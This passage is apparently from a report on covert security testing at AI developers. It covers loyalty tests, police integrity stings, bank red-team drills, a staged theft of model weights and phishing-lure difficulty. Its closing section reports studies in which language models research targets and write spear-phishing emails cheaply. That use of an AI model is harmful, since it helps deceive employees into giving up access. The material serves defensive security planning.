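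A vigilance test can stop once the employee has reported the approach, refused it or taken the unsafe action. If the tester continues, she will only collect real secrets she has no need to know. She has to stop if the employee becomes distressed or calls the police, so someone who can vouch for her must be reachable during the test.

### The Albert Invent exercise

The published case closest to an AI developer comes from Albert Invent, a start-up that sells an AI research platform to chemical and personal-care companies and holds their trade secrets. IT Brew reported in 2025 that the start-up's chief executive, Nick Talken, had hired the security firm Coalfire in 2024 to attack his engineers and had asked it to target the employees with the most privileged access.

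Coalfire emailed them a link, then phoned them in an imitation of Talken's voice, from what appeared to be his number, and urged them to click it. The firm made the voice with open-source software and audio from a public webinar, and says 30 seconds of speech was enough.

Some of the engineers were suspicious and rang Talken to check. He told them he had no idea what they were talking about, and that they had passed the test. A few others clicked. Single sign-on, which puts a company's applications behind one central login, stopped the attack there, and nobody gave up a password. Talken says the exercise led the company to speed up changes to its authentication.

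This account comes from the man who ordered the exercise and the firm he paid. Neither said how many people got a call, clicked or rang back, so the failure rate can't be calculated. No group got the email without the call, so the exercise can't show how much the cloned voice added. It does give an example of a technical control working after some of a company's most trusted engineers had been fooled.

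The engineers' defence would also be harder to copy at a large AI developer. Ringing back works because someone who fakes a number doesn't receive the calls made to it. But thousands of employees can't all ring the chief executive, so a large company would need a number that staff know and that someone always answers.

### Thefts at a Dutch university

Trajce Dimkov, a researcher at the University of Twente, ran one of the few entry experiments with published numbers. He lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff members, pretending to be conducting a user survey. He asked them to chain the laptops to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password. Then he sent students to steal the laptops. They succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to the University of Twente's *Stealing for science* (2012). Dimkov had told the university's security staff in advance so that no student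 would be jailed.

Some of the borrowers had left their doors unlocked. In other cases, students talked a cleaner or caretaker into opening the door, posed as technicians, or said they had left a laptop in their supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment. The students therefore often deceived someone other than the person responsible for the laptop. An AI developer that tested only its researchers would miss the receptionists, cleaners and contractors who can let a stranger in.

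Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, combined penetration tests with records of real thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role in preventing theft and that staff awareness mattered most. Universities are open to the public, so the finding may not hold for an office with turnstiles and guards. The study also doesn't show that tests make staff more aware.

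In *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (2010), Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues warn that a badly run test can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. They propose two methods meant to reduce those effects, and tried them out over two years of tests.

### Covert tests of guards and screeners

US government agencies have covertly tested guards and airport screeners for years, and the guards have often done badly. In tests reported by Fortune (2015), undercover investigators got weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials. One investigator set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

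Two years later, when ABC News asked whether the failure rate in a newer classified report was 80 percent, a source familiar with the report said that was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). Nobody outside government knows whether the two sets of tests were equally hard, so the figures don't show that screening improved. The newer figure also combined failures by screeners with failures of their equipment and procedures. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 had found persistent problems, but that the results were classified (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2019).

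More figures are public for the contract guards at US federal buildings. In 2024 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to enter with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife in their bags. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). The agency that oversees the guards ran nearly 500 covert tests between 2020 and 2023, and guards missed the item in about half of those too. GAO's sample was small and doesn't represent all federal buildings, but there is no sign that four years of testing had made the guards better at finding such items.

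GAO's explanation is that the agency learned little from the failures. The agency's records often gave no specific cause, and guards who failed didn't consistently get training on what had gone wrong. GAO recommended fixing both problems, and in May 2026 it still listed the recommendations as open. Airport security has had similar trouble. GAO (2019) found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had set no time frames for addressing weaknesses found in covert tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after a more recent round of undercover tests, the TSA had not responded to the inspector general's concerns five months later.

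Covert tests are also easy to spoil. Defense Daily describes a message on the TSA's internal network that told staff that the testers were travelling as a couple and that the woman's identity card showed someone of a different race. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the test had been compromised. At an AI developer, where staff use group chat constantly, a warning about a strange recruiter could reach everyone in minutes. That would ruin the measurement, although the company would want staff to share such a warning in a real attack.

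The screeners' failure rates don't apply to AI researchers. Screeners are paid to look for threats and examine bags all day, whereas a researcher is busy with other work and may meet one suspicious stranger in a year. The follow-up problem seems much more likely to recur, because any organisation's security team can count failures without finding out what caused them.

### Police tests of loyalty

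Police integrity tests give the best available evidence on testing loyalty. In a typical test, an undercover officer hands in a wallet full of cash, or colleagues stage a burglary scene with valuables in it and watch what the responding officer does. New York's police began using such tests in the 1970s. A force can test officers at random, mainly to deter misconduct, or test those it already suspects, mainly to catch or clear them.

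The consultancy KPMG reviewed New York's programme in 1996. Its findings survive in two later summaries: *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption* by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, and *Police Integrity Testing* (2020) by DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises on police reform.

| New York police, 1996 | Random tests | Suspicion-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the sample | 355 | 45 |
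| Criminal failures | 0 | 12 |
| Procedural failures | 7 | 1 |
| Tests of the most complex kind | 3% | 36% |
| Tests in which the officer was alone | 18% | 67% |

Suspected officers would be expected to fail more often than those chosen at random, but the random tests were also worse. In 15 of the 40 random tests that the reviewers examined, the officers did not appear to notice the bait, and in some cases they never left the patrol car. In most of the other tests, the officer was with a colleague who might have reported a theft. The absence of criminal failures among the 762 officers tested at random is therefore weak evidence that they were honest. KPMG concluded that the benefits of random testing did not justify its cost, and the force reduced random testing but did not end it.

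Even tests of police officers under suspicion often end without a clear answer. New South Wales ran 90 such tests between 1996 and 1999, according to figures that trace back to Prenzler and Ronken (2001). Officers failed 37 percent and passed 27 percent. Investigators referred 12 percent for further inquiry, and the remaining 24 percent were inconclusive or abandoned. The failed tests led to 51 criminal charges, just under half of them against civilians and non-police staff, so the tests also exposed people the officers were dealing with.

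The evidence that integrity tests deter misconduct is weaker than the evidence that they detect it. In Romania, 28 percent of the interior-ministry employees tested between 2007 and 2010 failed, compared with 16 percent between 2011 and 2013. U4 reports this as a possible sign of prevention. But a 2011 law forbade testers to provoke an offence and made the testing method public, so the later tests may have been less tempting or easier to recognise. Some people may also adapt instead of reforming. In Hungary, some traffic police began to demand bribes from more foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officials.

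Moldovan officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the first seven and a half months of 2014, or about two a month. After a testing law took effect, they reported 158 in the remaining four and a half months, or about 35 a month. However, the government had announced the tests beforehand and held 472 training sessions on how to respond to a bribe. Some of the reports may also have been about the testers' own offers. An AI developer could reasonably infer that announcing tests and teaching staff how to report may matter more than catching anyone, and that tests alone might achieve much less.

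Police tests also have an advantage that tests at an AI developer would lack. Officers handle lost property and traffic stops every week, and pocketing cash from a wallet is plainly theft. For a researcher, an offer of money for model weights is not routine, and the line between ordinary shop talk and a leak can be unclear.

### Two sellers among 2,000 staff

Staged offers are likely to be far too inaccurate as loyalty tests to justify acting on the results, though the worry behind such tests is reasonable. Sella Nevo of RAND, interviewed in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, argues that no head of an AI lab has 50 employees they could be 98 percent sure of. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that all were trustworthy would be only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

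Suppose that a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom would sell secrets. It makes a staged offer to everyone and flags those who seem willing. The test catches half of the sellers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else:

- Sellers flagged: 2 × 0.5 = 1
- Honest employees flagged: 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 40
- Share of flagged people who are sellers: 1 ÷ 41 ≈ 2.4 percent

If the company dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose 40 honest employees to remove one seller, and the other seller would still work there. For half of the flags to be correct, it would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent, or one honest employee in 2,000.

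These numbers are invented, but an honest employee could plausibly end up among the 40. She might keep a suspicious stranger talking to learn more before reporting him, treat the offer as a joke, or think that a paid consulting call is allowed. A seller could pass because the offer was too small, because he sensed a trap or because he already had a buyer.

Passing is also weak evidence of honesty. In this example it lowers the probability that someone is a seller from 0.1 percent to about 0.05 percent. DCAF reports that many police forces require officers to pass an integrity test before promotion. An AI developer that required a pass for access to model weights would gain almost no protection. A clean result for the whole workforce would not be very reassuring either. If 0.1 percent of the New York officers had been sellers and the test had caught half of them, testing a random sample of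 762 would still have had about a two in three chance of catching no sellers.

Retesting the 41 flagged people would help only if their second results were independent of their first. They probably wouldn't be, since someone who plays along with strangers out of curiosity may do so every time. Starting from other evidence helps much more. Suppose access logs and colleagues' reports point to 20 people, one of whom is a seller. With the same error rates, the test would flag an average of 0.5 sellers and 0.38 honest people, so a flag would be right about 57 percent of the time. That would justify a closer investigation but would still be a poor basis for dismissing someone.

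### Entrapment

Besides raising false alarms, a staged offer can create the wrongdoing it finds. An engineer in debt who would never look for a buyer, and whom no spy would ever approach, might still accept $200,000 from a persuasive tester. If the company then punished him, it would be punishing a betrayal that would not have happened without its offer.

The legal defence of entrapment usually concerns police and other agents of the state, but the moral objection applies just as well to a private employer. The defence varies by country, and Australia has none, though its courts can exclude evidence obtained through entrapment. Australian officials told the Parliament of Australia that a test should give its subject an equal opportunity to pass or fail. Australia's rules for undercover operations forbid authorising one that is likely to induce a person to commit an offence they would not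 otherwise have intended. Hungary requires a prosecutor to approve each test and forbids testers from coercing anyone into accepting an offer.

Defenders of loyalty tests say that fair selection and modest offers limit the danger. Choosing subjects at random does make it harder for a corrupt senior officer to use a test to get rid of a junior whistleblower, an abuse that Australia's federal police union feared. But it doesn't reduce the temptation each subject faces, and it produces the highest ratio of false alarms to true ones.

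Selecting people based on suspicion answers the entrapment objection better, because the employer starts with some evidence that the person was already inclined to do wrong. Most submissions to the Australian inquiry preferred it. But someone has to choose the suspects, which again creates an opportunity for abuse. The police union wanted an independent body to approve each test and to ask how often the same officer had already been targeted. Earlier tests matter because each additional one raises the chance of wrongly flagging an honest person. If each test wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people and the errors are independent, an honest person tested eight times has a 15 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

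Modest offers that are made once and dropped at the first refusal put the least pressure on people, but they are also the least like real recruitment. An employee's refusal of $500 from a stranger is weak evidence of how he would respond if a foreign royal courted him, as reportedly happened to the engineer in the OpenAI recorder case. A test that realistically imitated such an approach would be the most likely to corrupt someone who would otherwise have stayed honest.

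An employer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing whether staff report an offer instead of whether they accept it. The tester makes one approach and leaves before the employee has to answer. Employees pass if they tell the security team within a day. Those who say nothing may have forgotten the reporting rule or thought the offer too silly to mention, and the company can remind them of it without accusing them of anything.

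## Surprise drills for security teams and whole offices

A report from an alert researcher protects nothing until someone acts on it. Surprise drills test that second step.

A phishing test mostly records what each person does with a message, while a drill records how a group handles an incident. The employer can see when someone first noticed the attack, when they told a person with the authority to act, and when the attacker lost access. The employer can also see whom people called and whether they followed the written plan once they were tired and frightened.

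Suppose a red team starts copying a file at 18:00. An alarm goes off at 18:05, an analyst opens it at 18:50, and the manager who can disconnect the server doesn't answer the phone until 20:30. The alarm worked well, but the attacker had two and a half hours, mostly because the manager didn't answer the phone. A phishing test that only counts clicks would not have revealed this delay.

Response times from a drill are weak statistical evidence because a drill tests one team on one evening, while the San Diego phishing trial followed almost 20,000 people. A faster response the next year may only mean that the attack was easier or that a better analyst was on duty. Drills are better at finding specific faults, such as an out-of-date phone list, than at tracking progress.

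### How European banks run a secret test

The European Union has unusually detailed public rules for this kind of exercise. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks and some other financial firms to undergo staged attacks. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank (ECB), explains how to carry them out. The ECB (2025) notes in guidance for the banks it supervises that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

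A small "control team" inside the bank runs the test. The "blue team", the staff who defend the bank's systems, must not know about it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the technical standards, explains that defenders who knew would be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. Apart from the control team, only the bank's management body, the hired testers, the firm that researches likely attackers and the financial authority may know about the test.

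Preparation takes up to six months. The control team's leader recruits as few people as possible, including a senior executive, and gives the test a code name. The team chooses which of the bank's critical functions to test and sets "flags", the targets the testers must reach. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that contracts with the testers should forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, which rules out the staged offers of money that police forces use. A test manager from the authority checks the plans.

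The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the bank's live systems. The testers follow at least three scenarios and report to the control team every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, because a real attacker might have months longer to find a way in.

The defenders can't tell a staged alarm from a real one, so the control team has to. Some of its members are at the top of the bank's incident escalation chain, so they hear about serious alarms early. The testers log everything they do, which lets the control team check whether an alarm matches their activity. If it matches, the defenders carry on. If it doesn't, the bank may have a real intruder, and the control team's leader can suspend the test.

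The control team also limits what the defenders do. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the team should step in only when an escalation would harm the business or draw in outsiders who can't be included in the test. Its examples are a defender shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to the bank's supervisor or filing a police report. The team's leader then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible, so that the test can continue.

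At the end of the attack, the leader tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write a report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the blue team to write its own, with a timeline that matches its actions to the testers'. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it step by step. The bank then writes a plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it. US investigators found that the agency overseeing guards at federal buildings often skipped this part after its own covert tests.

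By the ECB's planning figures, each test takes 60 to 63 weeks and about 410 to 950 hours of the control team leader's time. These figures describe the procedure and aren't evidence that tested banks withstand real attacks better. An AI developer could copy most of the procedure, but it would have to find its own outsider to do the test manager's job.

### Facebook's staged intrusions

The best-documented drills at a technology company took place at Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. Threatpost's *How Facebook Prepared to Be Hacked* describes a talk that Facebook security managers Ryan McGeehan and Chad Greene gave about them in 2013.

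The first drill, codenamed Vampire, began at about 9:30 a.m. on 11 April 2012, when a security employee found a strange laptop behind a filing cabinet, connected to the corporate network. By 11:00 several security teams were working on the case. By 11:30 they had found that the intruders controlled some of the responders' own laptops, including Greene's, and were shutting down the team's searches of the network logs.

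A couple of hours later, an email arrived with screenshots of Facebook's code release system. The senders posed as the gang behind Koobface, a computer worm whose alleged creators Facebook had helped to expose. They demanded a public retraction and access to the network. Members of the response team began checking their own bank accounts and private email, and wondered whether they would keep their jobs. The next day, the team decided to rebuild the core of the corporate network from scratch. They learned that it was a drill only as they prepared to start the rebuild, according to Help Net Security's *Facebook’s in-house drills were crucial for smooth response to watering hole attack*.

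McGeehan wanted everyone to feel that it was "the worst day you've ever been through". The drill revealed how a team works when intruders may be reading its messages, which a tabletop exercise might have missed. But the organisers let the responders fear for their savings and jobs for more than 24 hours. A threatening email of that kind would probably also break TIBER-EU's ban on blackmail.

In the second drill, Loopback, on 31 October 2012, the organisers imitated Chinese attackers and recruited an engineer as an accomplice. He clicked an emailed link that exploited a software flaw with no public fix. The red team then used his computer to put a backdoor (a hidden entrance) into the code that ran Facebook's live site, which had about a billion users. They designed the backdoor not to run, but a mistake in it could have affected people outside the exercise.

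In early 2013, real attackers compromised several Facebook engineers' computers through a website for app developers. McGeehan credited the drills with making the response calmer and smoother. In *Exercise Is Good For You*, Singer and Friedman note that the staged attackers reached Facebook's production code and the real ones didn't, and they attribute the difference to the preparation.

The comparison is unfair to the team defending against the drill, because Loopback's attackers had an accomplice who had agreed to click and organisers who knew the company's systems from the inside, while the real attackers had neither. Microsoft and Apple developers were compromised through the same website, and Help Net Security reports that Facebook was the first to discover the malware and warned other companies. That suggests Facebook's security team was capable, but it may have been just as capable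 without the drills. McGeehan's view deserves some weight because he saw both responses, though he was also judging his own programme.

### Drills that outsiders took for real

At Facebook the deception stayed inside the company, but in two other cases it reached people the organisers had not told about the drill, with much worse results.

In August 2018, contractors told the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) about an apparent attempt to break into its database of tens of millions of voters. The DNC notified federal law enforcement and, the next day, told the public that it had stopped a hacking attempt (WHYY, *DNC says it thwarted hacking attempt on its voter database*). Late that night, it announced that the attack seemed to have been a test (Good, 2018, *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database*).

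The Michigan Democratic Party had approved a simulated phishing test that imitated the database's login page. CyberScoop reports that, according to the DNC's security chief, neither the DNC, the database's operator nor any vendor had authorised it. Accounts differ on who carried it out. Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, describes a technology company hired by the Michigan party, while MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018) describes friendly volunteers. The state party's chairman called the test a "misstep", according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says ‘Hacking Attempt’ Was Just a Phishing Test*.

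Staff detected the threat well in this episode. They noticed the fake page, reported it and reached the FBI quickly. But the test wasn't properly authorised. The state party used the database but didn't run it, and nobody at the top of the DNC's escalation chain knew enough to stop the call to the FBI or the public statement. An AI developer could repeat the mistake if one office tested a system shared with a cloud provider or a business partner.

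The drill at the Hawthorn Center, a state-run psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, did far more harm. On 21 December 2022, someone announced over the loudspeakers that two armed men were in the building and that shots had been fired. A lawyer for the victims said staff hid under desks, barricaded doors and messaged their families (Insurance Journal, 2024). An 11-year-old boy was given shampoo and soap to defend himself, according to the lawsuit as described by Expert Institute.

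The organisers had not told the patients or most of the staff about the drill. They also had not told the four police agencies that responded to the emergency calls, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024). Police with guns surrounded the two employees playing the intruders, Michigan News Source reports. An officer could easily have shot one of them.

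The victims described psychological injuries. Six employees and the parents of two children filed the first lawsuit in April 2023, according to Law & Crime's *Michigan agrees to pay $13 million over active shooter drill*, and four more followed. In January 2024 the state agreed to pay $13 million to settle all five, and a judge approved the settlement that October. The hospital admitted no wrongdoing. Fifty children and 90 staff members were to share the money, an average of about $93,000 each before any legal fees.

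Children in psychiatric care are far more vulnerable than engineers, so an AI developer that ran such a drill might face a smaller claim. But the Hawthorn drill had a flaw that would exist in any office. When a whole building believes that gunmen are inside, anyone with a phone can call the police, and no control team can intercept all those calls. A bank's control team can intercept a police report only because security staff escalate incidents through a known chain. This difference is a strong reason to announce any drill in which people would fear for their lives.

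### Announced and unannounced drills compared

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced drills for security teams. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where staff practise on a manikin in their usual wards or emergency rooms. Some hospitals announce these simulations, and others call in the staff on duty as if for a real patient.

Freund, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams*, planned 16 standardised simulations in an emergency department over eight days. According to *GENESISS 2*, a review of research on such simulations, teams given an hour's notice and teams given none reported similar stress and felt they had learned about as much. But an hour is short notice, and announced and unannounced simulations took place on the same day, so staff who had seen the first may have expected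 the second. The study also measured participants' own impressions rather than their performance.

Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent comparison, reported in *IN SITU*, at a trauma centre in Quebec. At each session, a researcher looked for hidden hazards that could harm a real patient, such as missing equipment.

| Quebec trauma centre, 2021 | Announced | Unannounced |
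|---|---|---|
| Sessions held | 13 | 5 |
| Planned sessions cancelled | 4 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| Hazards found per session | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Patients who left unseen, six hours before | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Patients who left unseen, six hours after | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Surprise did not uncover more hazards, although five sessions are too few to rule out a modest difference. It also made the sessions harder to hold. Nurses refused to take part in two of the unannounced simulations, and understaffing stopped two more. One nurse said colleagues left when they saw a manikin, to protest their working conditions. The simulations took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when nurses were exhausted, so refusals might be rarer elsewhere.

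Truchot and colleagues also report that significantly more patients left without being seen after the unannounced sessions than after the announced ones. Much of that gap existed before the sessions began. Nearly all the announced sessions started by eight in the morning, when the department was quiet, and the unannounced ones started later in the day. The number of patients leaving rose by 3.6 around announced sessions and by 4.6 around unannounced ones, a much smaller difference.

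The study can't isolate the effect of surprise, because the announced teams were volunteers who came in before their shifts, while the unannounced teams were whoever was on duty. Participants who preferred the announced format said it left time for a proper discussion afterwards, whereas people pulled out of a shift had to hurry back to their patients.

Other hospital research supports this. In *Unannounced in situ simulation of obstetric emergencies*, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) found that more staff favoured surprise drills after experiencing them, but a third found them stressful and unpleasant. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* describes a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. However, inspectors look at records and routines, which staff can't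 easily change in a few weeks.

There is no good evidence that surprise helps people learn more, but it helps measure how they perform. *GENESISS 2* concludes that unannounced simulations are better for assessing response times and how a team settles on a leader. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* adds that they show whether the team can find the patient from the message on its pagers. An announced drill can't test any of this if the team is already in the room.

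Full secrecy may not be necessary even for that. In the four-hospital study *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, staff knew from a written notice that simulations might happen, but most didn't know when or where. A company could give its security team the same kind of notice and still time the team's response.

### A staged theft of model weights

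Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether it could stop a theft of its model weights. Its red team creates a decoy, a file of random numbers with the same size, format and protections as the real weights. On a Friday evening, the team starts copying the decoy to an outside server that the company controls. It doesn't use the real weights, because the drill could then leak them.

How long responders have to stop a theft depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the company takes two and a half hours to cut the connection, as in the example with the unanswered phone, the thief has more than half the file. The company could fix the phone list, or it could halve the permitted transfer speed, which would give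 responders another four and a half hours regardless of who was on duty.

A surprise drill would also show whether the night shift recognises the file as model weights, whether anyone present is allowed to disconnect a server that researchers are using, and whether the team moves to a channel that the intruder can't read. If staff knew the date, the right manager would be ready to take their call.

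The most expensive thing the responders could do is shut down a computing cluster during a training run. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a 12-hour stoppage wastes $2.4 million, plus any work since the last saved copy. The control team could let the responders order the shutdown, record when they gave the order, and stop it before anyone carries it out. The team would need a member close enough to the switch to intervene.

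The responders may also suspect an innocent colleague. If the red team used a real researcher's account without asking him, guards might escort him out of the building, and his colleagues might remember the accusation longer than the correction. Facebook avoided this in Loopback by recruiting its engineer beforehand. An AI developer could do the same or use a fictional employee.

Planners also need to prepare for responders calling the police. The company could warn a contact at the FBI in advance, or have a member of the control team answer the number that responders would dial. Either precaution means the drill doesn't test the real link to law enforcement, but without one, a false report of stolen weights could start a national-security investigation and make the next report less credible.

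Public disclosure is harder to contain. The DNC went public within about a day, and it had only one statement to retract. Employees who believed a frontier model had been stolen might tell a journalist, a customer or a regulator, and those at a listed company might sell their shares. The control team should therefore end the drill before news of the supposed theft spreads beyond the responders. Executives can use a separate, announced exercise to rehearse the decision to disclose.

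A real attack could also begin during the drill, so any alarm that doesn't match the red team's log should end the exercise at once. The signal that ends the drill needs protection too, because a real intruder could tell the defenders that the attack is only a drill and get them to stand down. A phone call in an executive's voice isn't enough to confirm the signal, since testers at Albert Invent fooled some of its engineers with a cloned voice. The responders should call back on a number they already have and also confirm with a second executive.

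## How realistic an exercise must be

The decoy file in the weights drill matches the real weights file in size, format and protections, which the responders will see, but it contains random numbers because nobody will read its contents. Planners of any deceptive exercise can likewise choose which parts of an attack to copy closely. The choice should depend on what the company wants to learn, since copying every part would be expensive and sometimes cruel.

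### Six parts of realism

An exercise in which a tester poses as a recruiter and contacts a researcher can vary in several ways. The content of the lure is the job on offer and how well the message describes it. The tester could use email, a messaging app or a phone call, and could appear to be a stranger or a former colleague. The tester might know only the researcher's job title, or also their current project. The exercise could consist of one message or six months of lunches. The stakes are what the researcher expects to gain or lose, which could be as small as a free coffee or as large as a career.

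A tester can vary each of these independently. Improving the content, making the channel or identity more convincing, and learning more about the target mainly take the tester's time, although researching employees also intrudes on their privacy. When the deception lasts longer or the stakes rise, much more of the burden falls on the person tested.

### How the lure sets the score

In the San Diego trial, the choice of lure affected the failure rate far more than training did. Ho and colleagues report the rate for each of the ten lures.

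| Lure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.82% |
| Account login | 1.85% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.62% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% |
| OneDrive medical document | 9.20% |
| DocuSign request | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | 10.33% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.60% |
| Dress code | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | 30.80% |

The failure rate for the vacation notice was 17 times that for the password notice. Two of the trial's researchers said in a talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025), "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A security manager could send the vacation notice to argue for a bigger budget, or the password notice to report success.

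A lure's theme predicts its difficulty poorly. Lures about open enrolment and vacation policy both concern employee benefits, but their failure rates differ by 23 percentage points. At the European holding company that Tóth and colleagues studied, an alert claiming that the recipient's details had appeared on the dark web fooled nobody, although only about 90 people received it.

An employer who wants to track change can avoid the problem by sending the same lure to a new random sample of staff each time. The lure doesn't have to be especially realistic.

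### Rating a lure with the NIST Phish Scale

NIST, the US standards institute, developed the Phish Scale to put click rates in context. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

The tester first counts the email's cues, which are features that might warn or tempt a reader. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, disguised links, missing logos, deadlines and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts separately, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. An email with fewer cues is harder to recognise as phishing.

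Next, the tester rates "premise alignment", or how well the story fits the recipients' work. This involves scoring five elements as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The scores for the first four are added together, and the score for the fifth, previous training or warnings, is subtracted:

premise alignment = process + relevance + events + consequences − training

A result of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The tester then reads the difficulty from a grid.

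| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

For example, an email might warn staff at an AI developer that their reservation of computer chips for next week will lapse at 5 p.m. unless they confirm it. It begins "Hello" and comes from "Cluster Operations". It has ten cues: a lookalike domain, a display name that hides the real address, a button that hides the link, no logo, a deadline, an implied threat, a generic greeting, no contact details, an imitation of a work process, and a sender posing as a colleague. That puts it in the middle row, and its premise alignment depends on who receives it.

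| Element | Research engineers | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Relevant to the recipients' work | 8 | 0 |
| Fits current events, such as a chip shortage | 4 | 2 |
| Raises concern about not clicking | 6 | 0 |
| Previous training or warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| Premise alignment | 22 (strong) | 0 (weak) |

The same email is therefore "very difficult" for the engineers and "moderately to least difficult" for the recruiters. A company can't rely on a single difficulty rating that a vendor gives a template for all its customers.

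The scale predicts failure to some extent. NIST built it from the results of phishing tests, so those results can't independently confirm it. The trial at the American financial technology firm provides independent evidence, because the click rate there rose from 7 percent for lures rated easy to 15 percent for lures rated hard. A tester can therefore use the ratings to avoid a badly mismatched pair of lures. But the difference is too small to explain results like San Diego's, where the failure rates for two lures on similar themes were 23 percentage points apart, so a tester can't use the ratings to convert one campaign's failure rate into another's.

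Two of the scoring rules are also questionable. One counts imitation of a work process as a cue, which makes an email seem easier to spot, though the imitation may be what persuades people to click. The other deducts up to eight points for training, though the San Diego trial found that training made little difference. A company that trains its staff heavily may therefore rate its lures as easier to spot than they are.

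### AI-written phishing emails

Achieving "strong alignment" on the scale once required a person to study the target. Software can now do this for a few cents, and experiments since 2023 have tested how well it works.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a study with 112 participants, 30 to 44 percent clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails designed using an expert method and 19 to 28 percent for generic phishing. In a similar experiment a year later, AI-written emails did as well as expert ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Twelve percent clicked on a generic phishing email and 54 percent on one written by human experts. Fifty-four percent also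 clicked when an AI tool researched each person and wrote the email unaided, and 56 percent did when a person could correct the tool's work. The unaided tool cost about four cents an email, while the same work took 34 minutes by hand.

Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 72 percent. The participants had also volunteered to receive emails, many of which offered them research opportunities. The experiment is good evidence that AI had become competitive with experts, but its click rates shouldn't be applied to a workplace.

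*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,741 employees of a German university. The study's software searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the message, at a cost of about three cents per person.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
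| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0 percent click rate for the AI-personalised emails because they divide by emails sent. Among people who had information online, personalisation raised the click rate by about three-quarters. Roughly 600 of these people got a generic email, and about 6 percent of them clicked. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their comparison favours it because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing.

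In other respects the experiment probably understates the threat. The university had warned staff that phishing tests were coming, and the researchers chose small models that an attacker could run privately. Models available in late 2026 are far stronger. The 24 percent achieved by a senior security researcher, who spent seven minutes on each target, may be a better guide to what AI can do now.

More information about a person did not always make a better lure. People with the most material online clicked about 6 percent of the time, compared with over 12 percent for the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details, though people with long profiles may also have been warier.

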